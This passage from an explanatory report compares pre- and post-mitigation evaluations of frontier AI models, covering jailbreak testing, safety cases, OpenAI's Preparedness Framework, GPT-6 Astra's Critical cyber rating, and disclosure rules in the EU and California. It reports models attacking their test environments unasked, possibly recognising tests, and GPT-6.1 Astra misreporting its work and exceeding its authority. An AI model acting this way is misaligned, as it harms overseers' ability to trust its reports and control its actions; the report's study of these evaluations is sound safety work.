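When CAISI openly stated a malicious purpose in 30 cyber requests, GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even under a public jailbreak. A tester who used only those requests would have given it a low p and missed that it would build attacks when the task wasn't labeled malicious. In biology, it answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI also found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so multiplying full capability by compliance under attack can overstate the risk.

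*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of a newer Chinese model from Moonshot AI. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber work. The American models again ran without system-level safeguards, and the assessment has no matching results with those safeguards on, so it can't confirm a reversal. It does show how much the condition for a reversal depends on the choice of capability measure.

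In one test, models attacked a simulated company network, and a complete attack took 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5, about 1.7 times as far. Mitigations that let through less than 60% of the American models' work would therefore put K3 ahead. The American lead is larger when measured by completed attacks. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten and the best American model in seven out of ten, so mitigations would have to let through less than about 14% of that model's completed attacks to reverse the order.

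On the hardest ExploitBench milestone, running any code the attacker chooses on the target, K3 succeeded on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable American models succeeded on 20 on average. If an attacker needs that ability, K3's measured capability and residual score are both zero, so the American models would rank as riskier even if their mitigations let through only one attack in a thousand.

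### Conditions for a fair comparison

Testers should give both systems the same tasks, preferably chosen before seeing any results. DeepSeek's own evaluations placed its V4 Pro model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, used some that were not public, and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI also gave the models the same software tools and controlled how much text they could process. Without such controls, testers can rank the systems' capabilities incorrectly even before considering mitigations.

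Compliance tests need the same care because the wording of the prompts can change the ratio between two models. In the 300-prompt study, Mistral 7B complied with 91% of the original prompts and Gemma 2 9B with 12%, a ratio of about eight. With one set of altered prompts, the rates were 98.67% and 0.33%, a ratio of almost 300. Compliance also varies by subject. In *Unpredictable Safety*, the average ranged from 14.7% for requests about trafficking to 85.7% for surveillance. The models' order was fairly stable across subjects, with a correlation of 0.68, but not stable enough to infer a ranking in biology from one in cybercrime.

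Testers should also put equal effort into attacking each system. Using the same jailbreak on every model penalises a model that happens to be weak against it. For its cyber requests, CAISI instead chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. Picking the best of 30 can exaggerate an attack's success, since some attacks do well by luck. CAISI avoided this in a related test of whether hidden instructions could hijack a model, by choosing the attack on one set of scenarios and measuring its success on another. Testers who have time could also spend the same number of expert hours or the same amount of money attacking each system.

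A comparison also needs to state the access level, because the ranking for API customers may not hold for someone who has both models' weights. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added safeguards, as a person who downloads the model could run it, and warns that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluation practices were largely designed for closed models. Of the 37 open-weight model families they reviewed, only one met all four of their proposed criteria, and most met none.

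A report should give an uncertainty range for the ratio of the residual scores, not just for each score. Suppose systems A and B from the worked example had each been given 400 capability questions and 39 dangerous requests, and A had complied with four of the requests and B with 20. B's residual score would be 3.7 times A's, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 9.8. Almost 90% of the variance in this estimate (on a logarithmic scale) comes from A's four compliant answers. More capability questions would hardly narrow this interval, but 300 dangerous requests with the same compliance rates would narrow it to about 2.5 to 5.3.

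Such confidence intervals cover only sampling error. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report, with a stated margin of 0.9 points, and 24% in CAISI's joint assessment with UK AISI, published the same month. The difference is too small to affect a comparison with GPT-5.5, but it could change which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

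## What each figure supports in a release decision

To decide whether to release a system, a developer needs an argument that leads from test results to a claim about a particular kind of release. Ranking the system against another isn't enough. Engineers call a written argument of this kind a safety case, and safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out, deployment can mean anything from offering an API to publishing a model's weights, and an argument that works for one may fail for the other.

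A developer could base a safety case on either the pre-mitigation or the post-mitigation figure alone, but either argument would also need premises that the test can't establish.

### Low before mitigations

An inability argument claims that the model can't do the harm, whoever is using it. It has four premises:

1. With its mitigations removed, the model scored below the level at which it would give an attacker meaningful help.
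2. The testers drew out nearly everything an attacker could.
3. The tests covered every realistic way the model could contribute to the harm.
4. Nothing that happens after release will make the model much more capable.

If all four are true, the developer can release the model in any form, including as downloadable weights, because an attacker who removes every mitigation gains nothing dangerous.

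The closer a model's score is to the threshold, the more elicitation the evaluation needs. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a score of 60% and the model scores 55%. If the developer retested its older models with a year's worth of new tools and they gained eight points, this model could plausibly reach 63% within a year of release. A score of 30% would leave far more room for error.

Testers can also miss a harm because nobody told them to look for it. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model could therefore stay below every threshold and still help with a smaller attack. OpenAI leaves nuclear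 weapons out of its tracked categories, partly because it can't fully study their development without classified information. It also uses biology tests to assess a combined biological and chemical category, so a low result supports a claim about chemical weapons only if models' skills in the two fields rise together.

If problems emerge after release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can add mitigations or withdraw access. A company that has published the weights can retest the model, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

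An inability argument can also quickly stop holding for a developer's newer models. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even without mitigations, its most advanced models weren't capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity.

### Low after mitigations

A developer can instead accept that the model may be dangerous and argue that the mitigations keep attackers from using it. This argument also has four premises:

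1. With the release mitigations in place, the system gave the testers little dangerous help.
2. The testers were at least as skilled, patient and well equipped as the attackers who matter.
3. People will reach the model only through the access level that the testers used.
4. Nobody will steal the weights.

A low compliance rate on plainly worded requests does little to support the premise about attackers. A developer worried about people as skilled as UK AISI's experts, who broke every system they tested, has to argue that few such people want to cause this harm or that monitoring will catch them in time, and a compliance rate is not evidence for either claim.

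Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro shows how the access premise can fail. In Bowen and colleagues' chemistry tests, the model complied with only 10–15% of dangerous requests. But at the time, Google's cloud platform let customers fine-tune the model without restrictions on the training data, which the researchers say made its mitigations trivial to remove. The low compliance rate was therefore a reasonable guide to what a chat user could get from the model, but a very poor guide to what a customer could get by fine-tuning it. Google had published no pre-mitigation results that would have shown what such a customer could gain.

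Theft of the model's weights would bypass the tested mitigations altogether. Testing the model's answers cannot show whether the weights are secure, because that depends on the company's computers.

Confidence falls quickly when an argument needs several premises. If the premises about attackers, access and theft are independent, a developer who is 90% sure of each should be only about 73% sure that all three are true (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). If any of them is false, the test result no longer supports the release, although harm won't necessarily follow.

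### The four combinations of capability and refusal

Bowen and colleagues combined the two figures in a simple grid. It treats each result as a yes-or-no answer, which gives four possible cases.

| Before mitigations | After mitigations | Release decision | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capabilities | Refuses consistently | Likely safe through an API or with open weights | Allow for abilities the tests missed |
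| No dangerous capabilities | Often complies | May be safe to deploy | Strengthen mitigations before releasing more capable models |
| Dangerous capabilities | Refuses consistently | May be safe through a restricted API, but not with open weights | Protect the weights and make mitigations highly reliable before allowing fine-tuning |
| Dangerous capabilities | Often complies | Not ready for any deployment | Strengthen mitigations first |

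If a model lacks dangerous capabilities, the refusal result changes the developer's plans for later models but not the decision about releasing this one. If the model has dangerous capabilities, the result can determine whether the developer offers it through an API, but never makes it acceptable to release the weights openly.

The table is clear but doesn't settle the hardest cases. A model may score just below the capability threshold, or refuse every plain request but comply after seven hours of expert attack. Bowen and colleagues give no standard for "consistent" refusal. They recommend separate tests of how easily attackers can get around the mitigations, and call these essential for models with dangerous capabilities. A developer who has only measured refusals of plain requests therefore can't place a dangerous model in the third row.

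### Which figure applies at each access level

A developer often releases one model in several ways, and each needs its own decision. The table shows which figure to rely on.

| Access level | Figure to rely on | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or API | Post-mitigation, measured under attack | The pre-mitigation figure, to decide how strong the mitigations must be |
| Fine-tuning service | Post-mitigation, measured after testers try to remove refusals through the service | The pre-mitigation figure, as a worst case |
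| Open weights | Pre-mitigation, including further training by the testers | What attackers can already do with other models |
| Theft | Pre-mitigation, for the most dangerous version the company stores | Tests of the company's security |
| Internal use | Pre-mitigation for ability, and tests of how the model behaves with internal controls in place | Tests of monitoring and containment |

For a fine-tuning service, testers should submit training examples as a customer would, see whether the company's screening rejects them, and measure how the resulting model responds. If nobody has run this test, the developer should assume that customers can reach the pre-mitigation level.

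Internal use is harder to judge because the danger may come from the model rather than the user. OpenAI's 2025 framework distinguishes harm by malicious users from harm that a misaligned model causes on its own. Against malicious users, a developer can argue that the model's refusals withstand jailbreaks, that monitors stop people who get past the refusals, or that only trustworthy people have access. Against a misaligned model, the developer can argue that the model can't carry out harmful tasks alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch it, or that it lacks the permissions to do damage.

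A compliance rate is evidence for only one of these claims, that the refusals hold. It is almost no evidence about whether a model would do harm without being asked. OpenAI therefore requires mitigations against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. It has no equivalent rule for High capability in biology, presumably because hacking skills, unlike biological knowledge, could let a model disable the company's own controls.

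### OpenAI's rules of 2023 and 2025

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used the two figures for separate decisions. OpenAI planned to run the same tests on a model before and after mitigations, and to rate each version's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas.

| Decision | Rating used | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the model | Post-mitigation | Medium or below |
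| Continue developing it | Post-mitigation | High or below |
| Strengthen security against theft | Pre-mitigation | Required at high or critical |

OpenAI could release a model rated high before mitigations and medium after them once the company had strengthened its security. If a model was rated critical before mitigations and high after them, OpenAI could keep working on it but not release it. For any model rated critical before mitigations, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that the model wouldn't start critical-risk tasks without explicit instructions.

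Using the pre-mitigation rating for security makes sense. But under the deployment rule, a committee could mistake a post-mitigation score of zero, like GPT-4.5's on the biological weapons questions, for a large fall in risk. OpenAI had said it would look for the "worst known case" after mitigations too, which would have prevented this mistake as long as testers seriously tried to get past the mitigations.

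The rating also depended on who would have access. OpenAI counted restricting a model to trusted parties as a possible mitigation, so the same model could be rated medium for selected customers and high for the public. That is a sensible way to assess residual risk, but readers need to know which group a post-mitigation rating refers to.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it had replaced this scorecard. It dropped the low and medium ratings and kept two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs mitigations that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

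OpenAI now records evidence in two documents. A Capabilities Report contains the results that show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and most of these results are close to pre-mitigation figures. A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the mitigations against each, how well they work, and the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the mitigations, or find the mitigations inadequate and propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

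This is a better way to handle post-mitigation evidence because it doesn't require scoring red-team hours, classifier misses and account bans on the same scale as a chemistry test. But it also gives outsiders less to hold OpenAI to, because the company sets an efficacy threshold for each mitigation and the framework doesn't specify what those thresholds should be. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible than the old one, but criticizes OpenAI for generally not stating a level of assurance for its mitigations and so not committing to much.

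The committee also considers the risk from other companies' models. Under a clause on marginal risk, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable mitigations. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully raise overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own mitigations stronger than the other developer's.

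The clause affects how low the post-mitigation figure has to be, but not the capability result. It reflects a limit on what one company can achieve. But requiring stronger safeguards than a rival's is a weak standard when the rival's are very weak. If a competitor's system complied with 90% of dangerous requests, OpenAI's could comply with 70% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk would then have to provide most of the constraint, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met that condition.

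### The rewrite that began in August 2026

On August 18, OpenAI announced another change in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI said most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building.

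The main change is to decisions made before release. OpenAI wants the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and to bring together monitoring, alignment and security. These measures are expensive. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored, though this varies considerably.

In September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to document safety before continuing advanced training runs. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and not internal or external deployment. Under one guideline,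 developers would track whether models recognise tests and set a level of recognition that would block further work. Such a limit would make post-mitigation results more trustworthy.

When OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, 2026, it already required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. OpenAI tests both the model and its mitigations at each stage. During training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring.

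So OpenAI has changed its practice, but it doesn't appear to have published a third version of the framework. It still rated Astra against the threshold in the 2025 version. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) had also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets laws in California and the EU, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

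Other developers' policies also use both kinds of evidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that these policies include tests designed to elicit a model's full capabilities, as well as conditions for halting development and deployment if mitigations are insufficient. The test results have to be close to a pre-mitigation figure, while the decision to halt depends on how well the mitigations work.

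*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares how three companies planned to deal with misaligned models. Anthropic would write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. It would take high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. When a model reached an alert threshold, Google DeepMind would prepare a response plan and submit it for approval to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council.

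Anthropic's rule requires an argument about residual risk, so a high capability score alone could not settle the release decision. DeepMind's alert works more like a capability threshold, and the decision about mitigations comes afterwards. Neither rule sets a number for acceptable residual risk. Both date from 2025, and companies revise these policies, so they may not reflect what either company requires now.

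### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made two judgements about Astra, based on different evidence. The first was whether the model had reached the Critical threshold. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule this out, having rated earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol only High. On September 1, it announced that Astra was its first model to cross the threshold.

A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it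 found and used two zero-days during the test. In separate expert-led tests, Astra took over a computer through a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

The evidence that Astra crossed the threshold was mainly pre-mitigation, although OpenAI does not describe the tested model as helpful-only. OpenAI ran the benchmark tests with the access it gives selected cyber defenders, not with the ordinary product's settings. Leftover refusals hardly matter for this decision because they can only lower a score. They could make a dangerous model look safe, but they couldn't have pushed Astra over the threshold. Contamination or cheating could have, so the newer flaws and the expert tests are more convincing than the perfect benchmark score. The published examples cover only a few kinds of software, so OpenAI had to use judgement to extend the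 result to "many" critical systems. If it was wrong, it added protection that Astra didn't need.

The second judgement was that Astra's mitigations reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI pointed to better refusals, classifiers, closer monitoring of high-risk accounts, and monitors that can stop the model when it may be acting without authorisation. It also limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned customers the mitigations might mistakenly interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

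The general release therefore rested on post-mitigation evidence, while the restricted one relied more on trust in a small group of users. OpenAI's announcement gives no success rate for attacks on the complete product. The 91.5% refusal rate was measured without the production classifiers, so the product should do better, but a reader can't tell by how much.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without being asked. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test involved in the Hugging Face incident, and gave models tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none, both without active cyber mitigations. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't report the number of tests. If it ran 100 and saw no attempts, the true rate could still be about 3%. Astra may also have recognised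 that it was being tested. UK AISI later found, however, that a pre-release Astra carried out unrequested attacks in a simulation more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule on development. The 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified mitigations and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On August 28, after setting new requirements, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, and four days later it announced the Critical rating. The new requirements may amount to a Critical standard, but OpenAI hadn't published one in a revised framework for outsiders to compare them with.

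Outsiders can check only parts of the decision. Customers can measure refusals and false alarms in the ordinary product, and UK AISI tested a version without cyber classifiers. The makers of the affected software can confirm that the two zero-days are real, but they can't confirm that Astra found them without help. People without special access can't repeat the expert tests, observe the internal monitoring or see how the Safety Advisory Group weighed the residual risk.

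### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the opposite decision about Astra's planned successor. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, sometimes misreporting what it had or hadn't done. She said it also exceeded its authority more often, continuing with tasks without asking permission and using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

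These tests measure propensity, not how much the model can do or how often it helps someone who asks for a weapon. A model could refuse every dangerous request and still lie about its work. If alignment training counts as a mitigation, the results are closest to a post-mitigation figure, because they show the behaviour that remained after OpenAI trained the model to act as intended. But the usual misuse figures, from before and after mitigations, could have been identical for the two models, and then they wouldn't have shown why one was held back.

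OpenAI released Astra, which had Critical cyber capability, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which behaved worse in alignment tests. These decisions are compatible because OpenAI believed that its mitigations could control Astra's cyber capability, while GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour had weakened one of those mitigations. Monitoring might have caught many of GPT-6.1 Astra's unauthorised actions, but OpenAI wants future models to be aligned well enough that its monitors never have to stop them.

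Outsiders could verify much less about this decision than about GPT-6 Astra. They didn't have the model, and the interview includes no deception rates and no limit that the model failed to meet. Thezvi reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. The company hopes to train future models from the same base. Commercial and safety reasons may therefore both have favored withholding the model. Still, a company has little reason to invent safety problems with its own product, so a decision to withhold a model needs less outside checking than a claim that one is safe.

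### Whether one safety case is enough

Bowen and colleagues propose that companies always report both figures, even when one gives a convincing reason to believe that a release is safe. They consider the objection that a developer can stop testing once it has shown either that the unmitigated model lacks dangerous capabilities or that the released system reliably refuses dangerous requests. They reply that evaluations should also inform strategy. Testing refusals on a harmless model shows whether its mitigations might work on a more capable one, and testing the ability of a model that refuses well helps a company prepare for someone getting past the refusals.

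For an inability argument, this reply shows that the compliance rate is needed for strategy but not for the release decision. Suppose a model scores far below the threshold, the elicitation was strong, and the tests covered the relevant harms. Complying with half of dangerous requests would not make its release unsafe, because its answers wouldn't help anyone cause those harms. Bowen and colleagues' own grid allows such a model to be deployed.

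Measuring how often the system refuses dangerous requests is more useful when the capability score is close to the threshold. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its tests missed a dangerous ability. If the system complies with 50% of dangerous requests, there is a 5% chance that a given request gets dangerous help. If it complies with 5%, the chance falls to 0.5%. The refusals protect against a mistake in the capability test, so the developer has a reason to measure them before release. They don't provide this protection when the weights are open, so a developer planning to publish a model would do better to spend the time on more elicitation.

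A developer that relies on refusals usually needs the pre-mitigation figure to decide whether to release the model. A 5% compliance rate might be acceptable for a model that provides little more than a textbook and unacceptable for one that can guide a novice through building a weapon. The developer also needs the figure to decide how well to protect the weights. It could skip the capability test, assume the model has dangerous capabilities, and use its strongest mitigations and security, but that would be expensive and block more legitimate work than necessary.

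OpenAI's experience gives some support to the strategic argument. Less than a year after relying on its models' limitations in cybersecurity, the company needed mitigations strong enough for a High model, and then stronger ones for a Critical model. Testing mitigations early would give a developer more time to find weaknesses. But a refusal rate may not carry over to the next model, because developers change how they train refusals. Tests of classifiers, account bans and red-team methods are likely to remain useful for longer, because a company can reuse these tools with a new model.

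## Which figures are published, and which should be

A developer's argument for releasing a model can persuade outsiders only if they can see the evidence. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues read the safety documents of leading AI companies and found that few reported results from both before and after mitigations.

### The survey of early 2025

OpenAI came closest to full reporting, publishing both pre- and post-mitigation results for o1. Anthropic published mainly pre-mitigation results for Claude 3 and 3.5, stating whether each model had crossed a threshold. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with mitigations in place. It noted that the model refused more often than earlier ones but gave no refusal rate. Meta's one sentence about its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 didn't make clear whether the tested version had mitigations. Alibaba published a brief post-mitigation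 test of Qwen-2, and DeepSeek's document for V3 contained no safety evaluation.

Bowen and colleagues were arguing for more disclosure, so they had a reason to look for gaps, but anyone can check their findings against the documents. The survey soon went out of date. Their July 2025 summary still described OpenAI's system card for o3 as promised, although it had come out in April.

The outside evaluators METR and UK AISI mostly tested released models through an API, possibly because they had no access to other versions. They could check Google's claim that its models refused dangerous requests, but not whether a Claude model without mitigations fell below Anthropic's thresholds.

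### Reporting since then

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, compared eight companies' dangerous-capability evaluations in late 2025. The table summarises its findings.

| Company and model | Dangerous-capability tests reported | Version tested | Outside testing recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Biology, cyber, AI research | Released version, with helpful-only variants in some tests | UK AISI and Apollo Research, on alignment |
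| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Biology, cyber, AI research | Released version | SecureBio on biology, Pattern Labs on cyber |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Weapons, cyber, AI research | Not recorded | None |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Weapons and cyber, with few details | Not recorded | None |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Biology, chemistry, cyber | Released version | None |
| DeepSeek R1, Z.ai GLM-4.6, Alibaba Qwen3-Max | None | Not applicable | None |

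All these companies have since released newer models, so the table shows their practices in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI described their test set-ups and gave human baselines (scores from people who took the same test), while three of the eight companies mentioned no biology or cyber tests.

The table's results can't be sorted into before and after mitigations, because "released version" means the company ran its final tests on the model it later sold, but the testers may have switched off the classifiers around it. The Institute's comparison also has no refusal rates for unmitigated versions and no measure of how hard anyone attacked the mitigations. To find out whether a low score came from weak skills or from refusals, a reader has to check each company's own documents.

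OpenAI's September 2026 documents on GPT-6 Astra are fairly detailed but incomplete. They name the mitigations and report both capability scores and refusal rates, though both figures come from set-ups somewhere between a fully unmitigated model and the product customers use. OpenAI also counted an attacker's attempts but not the hours spent preparing them.

Outside evaluators now have more access to models than they did in early 2025. UK AISI has worked with helpful-only models from OpenAI, and both UK AISI and CAISI have tested American models with some mitigations off. They can check part of a pre-mitigation claim, but they have seldom published matching results with the same mitigations on.

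Developers report less about agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 products in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks, and only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For most of the others, even complete figures for the underlying model, from before and after mitigations, would not describe the product, because the tools can add abilities and the product may have different mitigations. Nine of the 30 had published capability benchmarks, often without any safety evaluation, so at least some companies were willing to publish scores that helped sales.

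The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring. It treats this as a problem for policymakers, who have little evidence on how well safeguards work in real use.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a 28-item checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Most criteria have a minimum level and a higher level for full credit. STREAM grades how clearly a company reports a test, not how good the test was, so a company could get full marks for an honest account of a weak evaluation.

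Three of the criteria bear directly on mitigations:

- **Version.** The report must identify the versions tested, state whether each had the full release mitigations or fewer, and state whether any was identical to the released model. For full credit, a company that tested only other versions must estimate how their capabilities differed from those of the released one.
- **Active mitigations.** The report must list the mitigations that were on in each test and state whether the testers tried to get past them. Full credit also requires a measure of that effort, such as hours, and the effect of any refusals, such as the number of questions refused.
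- **Other conditions.** The report must either give results from important variations, such as different levels of safeguards, or state that nobody ran them.

The last criterion makes STREAM weaker than Bowen and colleagues' proposal. McCaslin and colleagues think companies should ideally test models with and without safeguards, but a company can test only one version and still earn full credit if it explains why. STREAM also leaves out red-teaming, which provides much of the evidence on whether release mitigations work. A report that met every criterion would document a pre-mitigation figure well but might contain no useful post-mitigation figure.

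Even so, the checklist would prevent some common misunderstandings. In one of its examples, an invented model averages 47.3% under standard conditions. With better scaffolding, longer limits and the best of five attempts, it scores 63.7%. If the capability threshold were 60%, the developer could put the model above or below it by choosing the test conditions, and a reader who saw only one score wouldn't know this.

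Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and seven were met by none. Individual tests met fewer, with the best-documented ones meeting 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini, counting partial credit.

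None of the three reports contained a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. That statement matters most for checking a release claim. If a company decides after seeing the scores that they are acceptable, a reader can't tell whether any score would have stopped the release.

The o3 report also shows how a test's format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If a company used the easier format before mitigations and the harder one after, a reader could mistake the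 effect of the new format for the effect of the mitigations.

All three graders had helped write STREAM, and they admit that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements. To limit this, two of them usually graded each test independently before all three discussed it, and they invited the companies to object. Their conclusions don't always match those of the Future of Life Institute, which lists human and expert baselines for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas Reed and colleagues found only comparisons with other Gemini models. Google's chart showed only that the new model was better than the old ones. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and possibly level with them on the other three.

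### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act leaves many details to the Code of Practice, so it doesn't itself require a company to compare a model before and after mitigations. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included that requirement. Bowen and colleagues quote its Measure 5.2, under which a company would compare the assessed risk of a model "both with and without safety and security mitigations". The draft warned that significant changes were likely and that even unchanged passages might not be permanent.

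The final *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* keeps the comparison but words it differently. Under Measure 7.3, a company compares the risks with mitigations in place to the risks "with the model fully elicited". This is stricter in one respect, because testers can no longer just switch off the mitigations and then make little effort. It is also less definite, because a company might claim to have fully elicited a model by jailbreaking the version that refuses, even though jailbreaks can make answers worse.

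Both versions compare risks, and the Code lets companies express a risk in words such as "moderate". A company could therefore write "high without mitigations, low with them" and give no scores in that part of its report. Another clause makes up for much of this by requiring the company to include all evaluation results relevant to the risk, explain how the scores compare across model versions and settings, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must also describe every safety mitigation and its limitations, and list the conditions under which its argument for release would no longer hold.

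The company must normally give this detailed report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, redacted only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can allow up to 15 more business days for the full report, as long as the company provides its main justification at once. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The company can remove anything from the summary that would weaken its mitigations or reveal sensitive commercial information, so the public may not see either figure.

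After a model's release, the Code requires the company to let an adequate number of outside evaluators test both its most capable version and the matching version with the fewest mitigations, free of charge. The company can't normally delay their publications by more than 30 business days. But it writes the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the Code mentions a helpful-only model only "if it exists", so a company that never builds one could offer a version that still refuses requests. The requirement also doesn't apply to a model that counts as at least as safe as an existing reference model.

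The Code is voluntary, and it includes a warning, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. According to Bowen and colleagues, Article 92 of the AI Act also lets EU authorities evaluate a general-purpose model themselves through an API or other technical means, including its source code where necessary.

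OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company plans to meet these rules. OpenAI records its full assessment in a model report and publishes "details" in a system card or other document at launch. It commits to assessing residual risk and explaining why that risk is acceptable, but not to publishing scores from both before and after mitigations. It says it "may" seek outside testing. The document is also OpenAI's public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code, so a reader in Europe can learn from it how OpenAI makes decisions, but not what OpenAI found for a particular model.

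California's rules follow a similar pattern. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harm, but Bowen and colleagues point out that it didn't explicitly require results from before and after mitigations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California became the first state with a law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced models when the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025.

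SB 53 requires developers to publish transparency reports. According to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, these reports summarise a model's capabilities, intended uses, risk-assessment results, third-party evaluations and mitigations. The list doesn't include a comparison of capabilities with and without mitigations. A developer could therefore summarise its capability tests and describe its mitigations without reporting the results of the same tests with the mitigations on.

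*California SB 53* (2025) also requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and it provides a confidential channel for them. Pre-mitigation results are especially useful for judging internal use, but here only the state will see the evidence. According to the act's findings, reporting is meant to help the government monitor and respond to dangerous capabilities. A confidential report can serve that purpose, although it does little for customers or independent researchers.

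New York was still considering its own bill when California acted. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) says New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the law can't be the reason for anything companies have published so far.

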